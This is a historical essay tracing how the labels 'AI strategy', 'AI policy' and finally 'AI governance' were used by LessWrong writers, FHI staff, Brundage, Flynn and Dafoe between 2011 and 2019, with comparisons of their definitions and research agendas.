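# "AI strategy" and "AI policy" before "AI governance": what the terms meant and how one name replaced them

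## "AI strategy" among rationalists and at Bostrom's institute, 2011 to early 2017

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the field that studies them. The people who worry most about very advanced AI adopted the name fairly recently. Before 2018 they mostly called the non-technical side of their subject "AI strategy" or "AI policy", sometimes both, and they disagreed about the boundary between the two.

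These people belonged to two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well that the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Much of the vocabulary came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran at the University of Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years, and *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025) dates the institute's turn towards AI to the early 2010s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation in California, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity within effective altruism, becomes relevant in 2017 for its career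 guides.

A label was needed because the work had divided into two parts. One was the control problem, which is how to make a machine far more capable than any person do what its builders intend. That problem belongs to mathematicians and computer scientists. Solving it would still leave other questions open. The owner of a perfectly obedient machine may be selfish or foolish. Rival laboratories or states may be in too much of a hurry to use the solution. It may also matter a good deal which other technologies arrive first. No established discipline covered questions like these, and the people who asked them tried out several names for the work.

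### "Singularity strategy", 2011 to 2013

"The Singularity" was then the usual LessWrong word for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change runs away from human control. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and one of the forum's most respected contributors, posted *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* in 2011. He asked in which direction "we" should nudge the future to make a good Singularity more likely. By "we" he meant the Singularity Institute, FHI, LessWrong and their sympathisers. He also considered other ways to put the question, including asking what "quest" would save the world, which he took to be Yudkowsky's instinct. Dai distrusted that version because he suspected that talk of quests appeals to the part of the mind that shows off rather than the part that plans.

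Dai's own answer gives a fair idea of what a "strategy" was. He argued that Friendly AI, the community's term for a superintelligent machine with good goals, probably takes cleverer builders than a dangerous machine does, and that humans seem barely clever enough to build even the dangerous kind. A team that set out to build Friendly AI at that point would therefore be quite likely to fail, and might help somebody else build a dangerous one. Dai proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and trying to hold back serious AI work in the meantime. Yudkowsky had already argued for the opposite order, because enhancing human intelligence might be neither easier nor safer than building Friendly AI, and waiting for it could be fatal. The dispute was about the order in which humanity should acquire its technologies, and hardly touched on legislation.

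Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute at the time, explicitly distinguished the two kinds of work in *So You Want to Save the World* (2011). The essay was online by 28 December of that year, when inetsee (2011) linked to it on Hacker News. Muehlhauser asked whether scarce researchers should spend their time on "control problem" theory or on "strategic considerations", and he sorted the open problems into safe AI architectures, safe AI goals and strategy. He listed twelve strategy questions. Some look like political science, such as how to reduce the risk of an arms race over AI. Others concern forecasting, fundraising, or how much it would help to make the public more rational. The main thing the twelve share is that none is about designing the machine.

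The name stayed unsettled through 2012, though each version included "strategy" or "strategic". In March Muehlhauser began a series of posts with *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis* (2012), which used the term "AI safety strategy". In the comments Dai suggested further questions, including whether to call the subject "AI safety strategies" or "Singularity strategies". He preferred the second. On 1 April Muehlhauser published *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered* (2012), a list of twenty-five questions about what he now called "AI risk strategy". It included two of Dai's suggestions, as numbers 24 and 25, but not the one about the name. A LessWrong post of 6 June was titled "Strategic research on AI risk".

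The list of twenty-five is the best single guide to what the early label covered. Its first twelve entries repeat the strategy questions of 2011. Only one entry asks how to deal with governments and corporations, and in another Muehlhauser gave government intervention as an example of a subject that it might be dangerous to discuss at all. A surprising number are about the movement itself:

- how to recruit talent and attract money
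- how much to spend on security for a Friendly AI team
- how to make sure that such a team would be altruistic

Question 21 is about the value of strategy compared with "object-level progress". Strategy in this sense meant the thinking a small group does before it decides what to work on, and these texts contain little early AI governance.

Later in 2012 Dai complained that neither the Singularity Institute nor LessWrong had produced any good strategists. Muehlhauser conceded that the subject had bogged down, and he placed much of his hope in the book Bostrom was writing, which he expected to be entirely about "singularity strategy". By October 2013, a *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) simply contrasted "strategy research" with technical work, and one participant thought the technical work attracted very clever people more easily. The Singularity Institute had by then changed its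 name, which plausibly helped to retire "singularity strategy" too, though this is an inference from the dates.

### "Superintelligence strategy", 2014 and 2015

The replacement, "superintelligence", came from Bostrom's subject, by which he meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Shortly before his book appeared, Grace and Muehlhauser proposed in *Project guide: Concrete AI paths to influence* (2014) that somebody compile the concrete ways in which a machine able to outperform people in every economic role might gain power over world affairs. They said this would be useful for "superintelligence strategy" because anyone who knows the routes can try to block them, for instance with surveillance or better security. Elsewhere the guide uses the phrase "superintelligence forecasting and strategy", which places forecasting alongside strategy, although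 Muehlhauser had counted forecasting as part of strategy in 2011.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has the subtitle *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Several chapters deal with the control problem and the choice of a machine's goals. Chapter 14, "The strategic picture", covers the remaining questions, under headings on science and technology strategy, computer hardware and brain emulation, and races and collaboration between projects. Neither "policy" nor "governance" appears in the table of contents.

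The chapter's leading idea is differential technological development, which Bostrom had proposed as early as 2002 and Muehlhauser quoted in *So You Want to Save the World*. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of the rest. The reasoning is that people may be unable to stop a technology for good but still have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. It is easy to see that vaccines should come before engineered plagues, but Bostrom's cases, such as computer hardware, are harder. Katja Grace, who ran a *Superintelligence* reading group on LessWrong for MIRI, set out his reasoning about hardware in *Superintelligence 27*. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which is probably bad. It also lets builders succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have made.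 And if a lot of computing power is already available when the first capable program arrives, the program will go from modest to overwhelming ability faster. That leaves people less time to respond, but it also makes a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, more likely, and Bostrom saw some advantage in that.

For Bostrom, then, a strategic question was about the sign and size of an intervention's long-run effects, which often opposed each other. He kept this sense in chapter 15, where, as Grace summarised it in *Superintelligence 29* (2015), he recommended two immediate tasks, "strategic analysis" and building a capable, well-informed base of support. An important form of the analysis was the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could overturn a person's view of what to do, for example by showing that a seemingly helpful measure does harm. This was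 very different from Muehlhauser's questions about recruitment and donors. The "we" of the book is humanity, or at least anyone in a position to affect the outcome.

Labels on old web pages may have been added later. LessWrong now displays the tag "AI Governance" on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post about whether the leading AI project could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The forum introduced tags years after the post, so the tag shows how readers have since reclassified the discussion and isn't evidence of what Grace called it.

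In 2015 Daniel Dewey, a researcher who wrote an introduction to the field for students, divided research on superintelligence risk into technical foresight, strategy and system design. Technical foresight is the study of what properties superintelligent machines could have. System design is the engineering of reliable machines, or of containers for unreliable ones. Strategy is the study of how society can best reduce the risk of losing control of such systems, and Dewey thought it could also steer the other two areas by clarifying which of their questions matter. Muehlhauser had drawn much the same boundary in 2011, but he had contrasted strategy with the control problem, whereas Dewey called the whole field research on "the superintelligence control problem" and made strategy a part of it.

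### "AI strategy" as an institutional name, 2015 to 2017

Until the end of 2015, the labels had appeared mainly in forum posts, project guides and one book. Then "strategic" became part of an institution's name, when FHI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk set up the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, with Bostrom as director. MIRI shared the centre's first job notice in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute (2015) republished. The centre was hiring three research fellows: one in machine learning and the control problem, one in "policy work and emerging technology governance", and one in "general AI strategy".

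That notice uses the word in two senses. "Strategic" in the centre's name covered everything, including the control problem. "AI strategy" in the third post was narrower and excluded policy and governance, which the centre advertised separately. This counts against the view that "strategy" in this period simply meant what "governance" means now. The addition of "general" may mean that the strategist would take the wide view, while the policy fellow dealt with instruments and institutions.

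The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) soon grouped policy work with AI strategy. Its *Annual Review 2016* lists AI strategy as one of four research areas, alongside macrostrategy, technical AI safety and biotechnology safety. In the AI strategy section, FHI reported hiring Miles Brundage as "Policy Research Fellow" for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. The section also covered a survey of AI researchers' predictions, Toby Ord's study of lessons from the atomic bomb, a workshop called Policies for Responsible AI Development, evidence to a British parliamentary committee, and a new research group on the global politics of AI. FHI planned to strengthen the area further in 2017 and was recruiting an international relations specialist to help do so.

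Two papers that FHI reported there have the competing words in their titles. Bostrom finished *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in April 2016, and it appeared in the journal *Global Policy*. Openness here means sharing source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, or information about a project's capabilities and goals. In the abstract, Bostrom judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good for society, and the medium- and long-term "strategic implications" to be complex. For instance, openness might change how hard rival developers race one another. Whether it is good in the long term could also depend on whether one wants to benefit people alive now or to count the well-being of all future generations equally. The paper applies the approach of chapter 14 to a choice that AI companies were facing at the time.

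The other paper was *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, a December 2016 working paper by Bostrom, the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, FHI's research project manager. Its method is easiest to follow in the 2018 version, titled *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. To avoid arguing for any one ideology, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn supposed that a person now gives some weight *X* to an objective such as economic equality, and asked what weight the same person should give it in the special circumstances *Y* of a transition to superintelligence. The answer is a function, *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*). If the function is simple, for example if it increases *X* whatever *X* is, people who disagree about equality can still agree on the direction in which policy should move. If every ideology needed its own rule, the function would be just a lookup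 table and the exercise would fail.

They thought that some simple patterns do exist. In their scenario the risk that AI destroys humanity is not very small, so nearly everybody has reason to want more effort than in ordinary times on safety and on preventing failures of global coordination, such as a race in which developers skip precautions to be first. They left concrete policy options to later work, and this "policy" paper was hardly less abstract than the "strategic" one. The papers differed more in their task. The "strategic" paper traced the consequences of a choice, while the "policy" paper set out criteria for judging proposals. FHI described the working paper as about "coordination and governance", and the 2018 version defined governance broadly enough to include norms and arrangements from companies, investors and non-governmental organisations.

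In its first quarterly update of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) then defined AI strategy as understanding "how geopolitics, governance structures, and strategic trends will affect the development" of advanced AI. It defined macrostrategy as understanding which crucial considerations shape what is at stake for humanity's future. Bostrom's 2014 phrase was now used for the more general field, in which AI was one topic among several, while AI strategy still covered the politics.

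The definition is not very good, since it uses "strategic trends" to explain strategy, but it does show a change in emphasis. Dai had asked in 2011 where to intervene, whereas FHI in 2017 promised to understand the forces already affecting AI. "Governance structures" are now part of the subject, but only as one of these forces. The definition doesn't mention designing new institutions to govern AI, which became a large part of the later field's work.

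Even FHI did not separate the terms consistently. Its staff reported on macrostrategy and AI strategy under a joint heading, and in the same update described the work of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre as "AI policy". The next update, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), repeated the definition word for word and noted that funding for AI strategy work had grown slowly. It also announced that Brundage had written a guide for 80,000 Hours to bring more people into the area. It first described the guide as being for future workers in "AI strategy", and further down called it "a career guide for AI policy and strategy".

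## "AI policy" and "AI strategy" in the 2017 career guides by Brundage and Flynn

In 2017 "AI strategy" was still an insiders' term, but a much larger group of lawyers, officials and academics already used "AI policy", and few of them had superintelligence in mind. Bostrom's institute had sometimes combined the two words. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, gives the title of a $1.5 million project for Bostrom's Oxford-Cambridge centre as "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy". In 2017 two members of the institute's staff each wrote a guide for people who wanted to work in the area, and they distinguished the words in opposite ways.

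### "AI policy" in general use, 2016 and 2017

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held four workshops on AI in 2016. Its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* came out on 12 October. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* says the report covered the state of the technology, its applications and the questions it raised for society and public policy. The White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* in December.

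*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) gives a good idea of what people then counted as AI policy. Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, defined policy as the decisions that societies make, "through their governments", about what to permit and what to encourage. They asked who should pay when a driverless car built from many firms' hardware and software goes wrong, how to prevent biased decisions about individuals, and how to manage the disruption of work. Their list also included an arms race in autonomous weapons.

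Some people in the industry thought all this was premature. Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, had told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation". Brundage and Bryson replied that governments already had an AI policy, whether or not they called it one. Some of it was direct, such as the rules for driverless cars and drones. Patent and liability law served other purposes but affected AI indirectly. In other areas, such as schooling and town planning, officials hardly influenced AI at all but would plan better if they knew what it might soon do.

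*AI Policy, Now and in the Future* discusses many of the same questions, including who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes and how to stop AI systems from discriminating unlawfully. It is part of a September 2016 report by a panel of experts for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel noted that in the United States, the aviation regulator handles drones and the food and drug regulator handles diagnostic software. The panel expected AI to advance gradually. On that assumption, it makes sense to start from the existing agencies and give them more technical expertise, which was the panel's first recommendation.

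*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017) is unusual in defending the word "policy" itself. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had hosted the first White House workshop, rejected "ethics" and "governance". He argued that ethics has no hard means of enforcement, so companies will prefer it to binding rules. He thought "governance" leaves it unclear who is governing what, and that much of the literature on it assumes authority will or should pass from the state to others, in this case industry. "Policy", in his view, keeps the public interest first and leaves room for new laws without requiring them. Calo cited Brundage's career guide in a footnote as another interpretation of the subject. He discussed the danger to human survival last, under the heading "On the AI Apocalypse", and called the fear of it "oddly tenacious", though he granted that if the fear were justified, the danger would seem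 to dwarf every other policy concern.

### Brundage's guide: strategy inside policy

In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage (2017) used the lawyers' word "policy" in a wider sense. 80,000 Hours published the guide in early June, when he was a research fellow at FHI. He defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI", and chose "societal" rather than governmental because many different decision-makers take part. Under this definition, a company that chooses whether to release its source code is making AI policy. In his paper with Bryson ten months earlier, the decision-makers had been governments.

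Brundage gave "AI strategy" one sentence and hardly treated it as a term of his own. He wrote that people "sometimes" use it for the study of the big-picture questions in AI policy, such as whether we should want AI to be in few hands or many, and which research problems should come first. Strategy in the guide is therefore a part of policy, and most of its questions fall in the half he called "long-term AI policy".

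80,000 Hours has edited Brundage's guide since 2017 (its reading list now includes an article from 2022), so the current wording may differ from the original. The definitions of short-term and long-term issues match those that Prunkl and Whittlestone quoted in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). The definitions of policy and strategy are harder to confirm. They were the same in July 2025 as in July 2026, but they could have changed in the eight years before that.

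For Brundage, short-term AI policy meant the issues that society is "grappling with today": liability for driverless cars, relatively small-scale job losses, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. The Stanford panel and Calo's essay covered roughly the same issues. Long-term AI policy meant issues that arise only when AI is much more advanced, or that become much more serious then, particularly if it advances rapidly. He mentioned safety risks, and geopolitical instability over machines at or above human level.

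He also called his own distinction "not very solid". The long-term issues would arrive early if people were overestimating the time needed to reach advanced AI, and the most severe economic effects might take longer to appear than the safety problems.

Prunkl and Whittlestone found a more basic problem, which was that Brundage had defined the short term by when an issue arises and the long term by how capable the machines are, so the two definitions don't divide the subject cleanly. An unfair algorithm in use today is a short-term issue by his definition, yet it may entrench inequality for a very long time. They thought the two labels conflated four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead one looks for its effects, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. They also suspected that researchers had neglected issues that fell between "immediate" and "very long-term".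 *Bridging the Gap* (2021) warns that a perceived split between near-term and long-term camps can become self-fulfilling.

The split mattered to Brundage because he thought the long-term issues had higher stakes and fewer people working on them, so one more person could expect to do more good there. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy was specifically about the highly capable systems of the future, while a larger and faster-growing body of work dealt with matters like driverless cars and drones. He gave no count to support the figure, and it is best read as an informed impression, but his argument requires only that the share be small. The estimate also depends on his using "policy" to cover near-term questions as well as long-term ones.

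Brundage described two main kinds of AI policy job, though one person may do some of both. Researchers develop and evaluate ideas, and can work in a university, a company, a charity or a government. Practitioners put ideas into effect. They need relatively stronger social skills and should generally aim for as senior a post as possible in a government or a major AI company. Brundage thought practical work on long-term issues would probably not become especially critical for years, and he warned that careless work could do harm. For example, telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals, while saying too little about cooperation, might help start an arms race.

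The guide's contributors did not stick to these definitions. In an appendix, Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was asked how much office politics matters to people working on "AI strategy". He said it was likely to matter a great deal for practitioners and less for researchers. Brundage had defined strategy as a kind of study, which would have researchers but no practitioners.

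The two terms were even less distinct in conversation. In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) asked Brundage which "policy or strategy questions" were most important, without suggesting that the two differed. Brundage began with weapons and the transparency of algorithms, then turned to competing developers who might skimp on safety. As a possible remedy, he imagined giving developers the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring. He admitted that the field did not yet have anything "super actionable". The guide still links to the interview under the title "The world desperately needs AI strategists", but the title on the interview's own page now has "AI strategists and policy experts".

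### Flynn's post: strategy before policy

Carrick Flynn managed FHI's AI strategy programme and had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year when he posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 September 2017. He stressed that the advice was personal. Flynn (2017) defined AI strategy research as the study of the best way for humanity to "navigate the transition" to advanced AI, including the political, economic, military, governance and ethical sides of the transition. He had adapted the definition from Dafoe and from Muehlhauser, who had been drawing up lists of strategy questions since 2011.

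Flynn's definitions include "AI policy" only as "AI policy implementation", which means doing what is needed to get through the transition safely. Most of this work is persuasion and administration, such as lobbying, communications and allocating funds. Like Brundage, Flynn did not confine it to governments, and he expected a great deal of it to happen in companies and charities. But he classed the research as strategy rather than policy.

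Flynn also argued that strategy had to come before policy, and that strategy was stuck because its questions were enormous, poorly defined and entangled with one another. He thought it needed "disentanglement research", a term he made up for the post and called "squishy". It meant clarifying ideas in an area where people have not yet settled the core concepts, questions or methods. Disentanglement is a type of research that could be useful in any field, as quantitative research is, while Flynn saw AI strategy as a field, like welfare economics, that needed a lot of disentangling at its early stage.

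Ben Garfinkel, one of the commenters on Flynn's draft, gave as an example the question of which scenarios for AI development are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or jump suddenly from roughly present-day systems to machines better than people at nearly everything. He thought something in between was more likely than either. People who had argued about this for years found it difficult to explain to one another the scenarios they had in mind, partly because terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were vague. With a good classification of scenarios, researchers could say that a given policy would help in two of them but not in a third. Garfinkel thought the field had not got that far.

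Flynn admired Bostrom's skill at this work and said he could not reproduce it. He believed the ability was rare, did not necessarily go with other talents, and could be reliably identified only from past success. His best advice on method was to read around, find a topic, and then "do magic". One reader complained that nobody could take up disentanglement research without seeing three examples of it. Todd (2021) still used the term in careers advice in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*.

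Flynn argued that policy implementation was "mostly stalled" until strategy advanced. He thought nobody yet had good answers to whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, or whether there should be strict liability for AI accidents. He had heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and competition law might be harmful in this area, and that invasive surveillance might be beneficial. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, since it is difficult to pass the opposite of a law you recently lobbied for.

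Flynn allowed a few exceptions. Governments could safely fund safety research, commit themselves to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. He more tentatively suggested joint research projects between governments in relatively neutral countries. In an endnote, he quoted Brundage's objection that big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue. Brundage wrote that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections.

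### Objections to the waiting list

Jade Leung, another reader of the draft, pointed out that Flynn's scheme had no place for studying the available policy mechanisms and working out which would best carry out a strategy. That work is research, not implementation, but it is much more specific than asking how humanity should approach advanced AI. Flynn agreed that the gap was important and published her comment in an endnote, but he left his definitions as they were. The gap is serious because much of what Brundage called policy research is work of this kind.

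The best reply to the advice to wait came from a commenter who claimed an inside view of Washington. The commenter argued that some of the uncertainty might never go away, and that others would not wait for it to. China had published a national AI plan a few months earlier, and American think tanks were starting AI programmes. If the strategists recommended nothing, people who had thought less about safety would make policy anyway, and would gain influence by being early. The commenter did not call for immediate action but wanted the community to ask how much uncertainty it was willing to accept.

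Another commenter doubted that thinking hard was the right method. This person wrote that ten clever effective altruists could draw up neat hypotheses about the medical establishment, and somebody with years of experience there could refute them in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how governments and companies really behave, the field may need people who have worked in them more than it needs disentanglers.

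These objections seem to matter more for Flynn's order of work than for his definitions. One can accept that strategy is the field and policy the execution, and still think that people learn things from execution that they can't learn from research. Flynn did ask for people with high-level experience of policy and diplomacy, but mainly to help answer strategic questions.

### Two questions under both schemes

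Brundage listed openness, or whether AI developers should publish their research, among "additional questions in AI strategy". Publishing could speed up science and make it harder for one group to dominate, but it could also help malicious users and encourage races. Since Brundage treats strategy as part of policy, openness is also a policy question for him, and his reading list describes it as one of the biggest issues in both short-term and long-term AI policy. Flynn put "research openness" in his list of tangled strategic topics. For him, it would become a matter of policy only once somebody had an answer and began persuading laboratories or governments to adopt it.

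Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its product does even if the company was not careless. Brundage's first example of short-term policy was liability for driverless cars, so a lawyer who compared liability rules for them would be a policy researcher, and an official who drafted one would be a practitioner. A rule for accidents with far more advanced systems would be long-term policy. For Flynn the same proposal had to wait, because whether strict liability is desirable might depend on strategic questions, such as whether it would slow down reckless developers or only cautious ones, and whether slowing down is good. The lawyer's comparison of rules is the work that Leung could not find a place for.

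| Task | Brundage | Flynn |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how open AI research should be | Strategy, within AI policy | AI strategy research |
| Comparing liability rules for driverless cars | Short-term AI policy research | No clear place |
| Getting a liability law passed | AI policy practice | AI policy implementation, mostly on hold |

Brundage thus treated strategy as part of policy, while Flynn used "policy" for what people do to pursue the goals set through strategy. Flynn did not make policy a part of strategy, although he quoted a draft by Dafoe that made it one of four parts of AI strategy. Brundage and Flynn used the terms differently even though each had given feedback on the other's piece and Dafoe had commented on both. Flynn called his terms tentative and invited readers to discard them afterwards. The forum now labels his post "No longer endorsed", so it is evidence of how he used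 the words in September 2017, not of what he thinks today.

The two guides differed less in their practical advice than in their vocabulary. Brundage and Flynn both wanted more research on the large questions and expected long-term policy work to matter more later, and Flynn referred readers to Brundage's guide for how to prepare for it. They differed on what a person could do immediately. Flynn told most readers, including extremely talented ones, that they would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. He said that those who thought they could do disentanglement research should find a question and try. People with certain expertise, such as Chinese politics or forecasting, should get in touch, and experienced managers could apply for operations jobs. He advised everyone else to build a career in a position of influence, ideally in the US federal government, and to be ready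 to move quickly.

A law graduate who took a job working on driverless cars would already be working in AI policy by Brundage's account, but still preparing for it by Flynn's. Brundage's guide places her job in the more crowded half of the field and suggests that she could use the experience to move to the long-term questions.

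## How "AI governance" became the general term, 2017 to 2019

In September 2017, Flynn listed governance as one of five dimensions of AI strategy. Eleven months later, Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for the whole subject under the title *AI Governance*. Apart from the name, his definition was almost the same as Flynn's. Most of the change happened in the last months of 2017 and can be seen in the names that Dafoe and FHI gave to their talks, teams and drafts.

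### From "grand strategy" to the Governance of AI Program

By January 2017, Bostrom was using "governance" in a broad sense. In a talk that month, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, he asked what people could do now to make a good outcome as likely as possible. He answered that they should solve intelligence, "scalable control" (control that keeps working as machines become more capable) and the "AI governance problem". Although he directed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, he used "governance" as the contrast to the control problem, where Muehlhauser had used "strategy" in 2011.

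Bostrom used openness to show how the two problems interact. He guessed that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead of its nearest follower if developers shared little, and a few months ahead if they shared a lot. A smaller lead makes it less likely that one small group takes all the benefits. But if making a system safe takes significant extra work after the system is otherwise complete, a developer with a two-year lead has time for that work, while one with a two-month lead may lose the race by doing it. How large a lead is needed therefore depends on how hard control is, and governance affects how large the lead will be. Bostrom recommended openness for the time being, while the leading groups prepared to coordinate or pool their research later and to hold back results until it was safe to share them.

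Dafoe worried about the same kind of race, but at EA Global: Boston 2017, a conference for effective altruists, he called for research on "AI grand strategy". Scholars of international relations use "grand strategy" for the way a state directs all its means towards its highest long-term interests. Dafoe applied the term to the interests of humanity. He described two broad ways to reduce the risk from AI: AI safety, which needed computer scientists and mathematicians, and AI strategy. Governance was the last topic he listed under strategy, after arms races, military uses and the economics of national champions. It ranged from the algorithms that courts use in sentencing to the voting rules of whatever organisation would decide how to deploy a superintelligence. The host introduced Dafoe as a builder of FHI's "AI Politics and Policy Group", so the audience heard "politics", "policy", "strategy"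 and "governance" in the same session.

"AI strategy" was still the official name that autumn, and the Future of Humanity Institute's (2017) update for the third quarter listed it as a focus area alongside AI safety. Dafoe had taken a year's leave from Yale to work with the institute, where he was organising the "strategy team" with Flynn and writing "an AI Strategy research agenda". Jade Leung had just joined the team to study how to design a global governance regime, which was still a topic within strategy. Dafoe also led a Global Politics of AI Research Group, and on 26 October he presented a research agenda to an international relations colloquium at Oxford under the title *The Global Politics of the AI Revolution* (Dafoe, 2017). At that point "politics" must have looked at least as likely as "governance" to become the general name.

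The Future of Humanity Institute was using the new name by the end of 2017. Its update for the last quarter of that year (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018) announced the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but concentrate on future advanced systems. FHI still used "policy" too, and was advertising an "AI Policy and Governance Internship".

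The organisation is older than the name. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director Ben Garfinkel dated the founding to ten years earlier, or about 2016. That year, Dafoe decided because of DeepMind's program AlphaGo that he couldn't wait until he had tenure to work on AI, and he contacted Bostrom, as he recalled in the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). *Governing AI* (Creighton 2018) instead traced the programme to Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre of 2015. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI's Sandberg (2024) used the word "governance" in describing a still earlier period. He wrote that "AI safety and governance" became one of the institute's signature topics, in a passage about the years when Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*.

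### One research agenda, two names

The title page of Dafoe's research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018. In September 2017, Flynn quoted a draft in which Dafoe divided "AI strategy" into four research clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy. Several sentences from that draft reappear in the agenda almost unchanged, so it was very probably an early version of the same document. The July 2017 date therefore doesn't show that Dafoe was already calling the whole field "AI governance".

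Dafoe had revised the scheme by December. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, he defined the "AI governance problem" as that of "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" to make the development and use of advanced AI as beneficial as possible. He now divided the problem into three clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics and AI governance. He gave the same definition and clusters in a talk of the same title at Stanford on 25 January 2018 (Dafoe 2018). In both talks "AI governance" meant both the whole problem and one part of it, so someone who offered to work on AI governance might have meant forecasting technical progress or designing an international treaty.

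In the agenda, Dafoe removed this ambiguity by renaming the part "AI ideal governance" and keeping "AI governance" for the field. He changed the list again in *AI strategy, policy, and governance* (Dafoe 2019), a talk at the Beneficial AGI conference on 5 January 2019, where he brought policy back as a fourth part. His slides describe policy as the translation of long-term goals into near-term actions.

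| Text | Whole subject | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Dafoe that Flynn quoted, September 2017 | AI strategy | Technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance, AI policy |
| Dafoe at NIPS, December 2017, and Dafoe at Stanford, January 2018 | The AI governance problem | Technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance |
| Agenda by Dafoe, August 2018 | AI governance | Technical landscape, AI politics, AI ideal governance |
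| Dafoe at Beneficial AGI, January 2019 | The governance of AI | Technical landscape, politics, ideal governance, policy |

The definition of the field changed even less than the list of parts. Flynn had defined AI strategy research using the words "how humanity can best navigate the transition", and Dafoe's agenda used the same words to define AI governance. Both then listed the same five dimensions in the same order: political, economic, military, governance and ethical. The list makes sense for strategy, but it makes governance a dimension of itself, which suggests that the new term was put into the old definition without revising the rest.

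Dafoe also kept his analogy for the clusters, which compares the problem to building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel. Politics is about the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may harm one another to get them. In the draft, governance meant understanding how infrastructure, laws and norms could make the best city, and proposing "ideal masterplans" for it. The agenda has nearly the same sentence under "ideal governance", so the adjective in the new label came from the old description. Dafoe cut another sentence from the draft, about crafting the actual policies for building the city, but he missed a remark further on that still calls work on the technical landscape a foundation for the later study of "AI politics, ideal governance, and policy".

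The group may have left policy out because it had little to put there. Leung told Creighton in August 2018 that the group did not yet have robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term. By the following January there was at least one candidate, the "windfall clause", which Dafoe presented in the policy part of his slides. It was a promise by AI companies to distribute their profits above some very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. The 2016 paper *Policy Desiderata* came earlier in the talk, under ideal governance, despite its title.

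The new name did not make the subject any more conventional. To motivate it, Dafoe asked readers to suppose that a leading laboratory expects to achieve superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months, if it makes a big push. The AI governance problem was to prepare for that situation and for every other high-stakes effect of advanced AI. He was writing for people who gave priority to extreme risks, and he described four:

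- totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to overthrow
- war between great powers
- superhuman systems whose aims do not fully match human values
- competition that repeatedly forces people to give up what they value in order to keep up

For an overview of the field he recommended *Superintelligence*, and in particular four chapters that included "The strategic picture".

This evidence suggests that the label changed more than the subject did. The design of institutions did become more important than in FHI's definition of early 2017, but Dafoe had already made it one of his four clusters while he still called the field AI strategy.

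### Possible reasons for the change

Nobody at FHI seems to have published a reason for the new name, so any explanation of the choice is an inference, even if the facts behind it are well documented. The closest thing to a stated reason is a remark by Dafoe in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. The interview came out in May 2018, but they probably recorded it in late 2017, in the middle of the change, because Dafoe had just given a talk at EA Global London and referred to "2017 AI". He said that "AI strategy" was what the community had "historically called it", and added, "We can also call it AI governance or AI politics or other terms." He seems to have regarded the names as more or less interchangeable.

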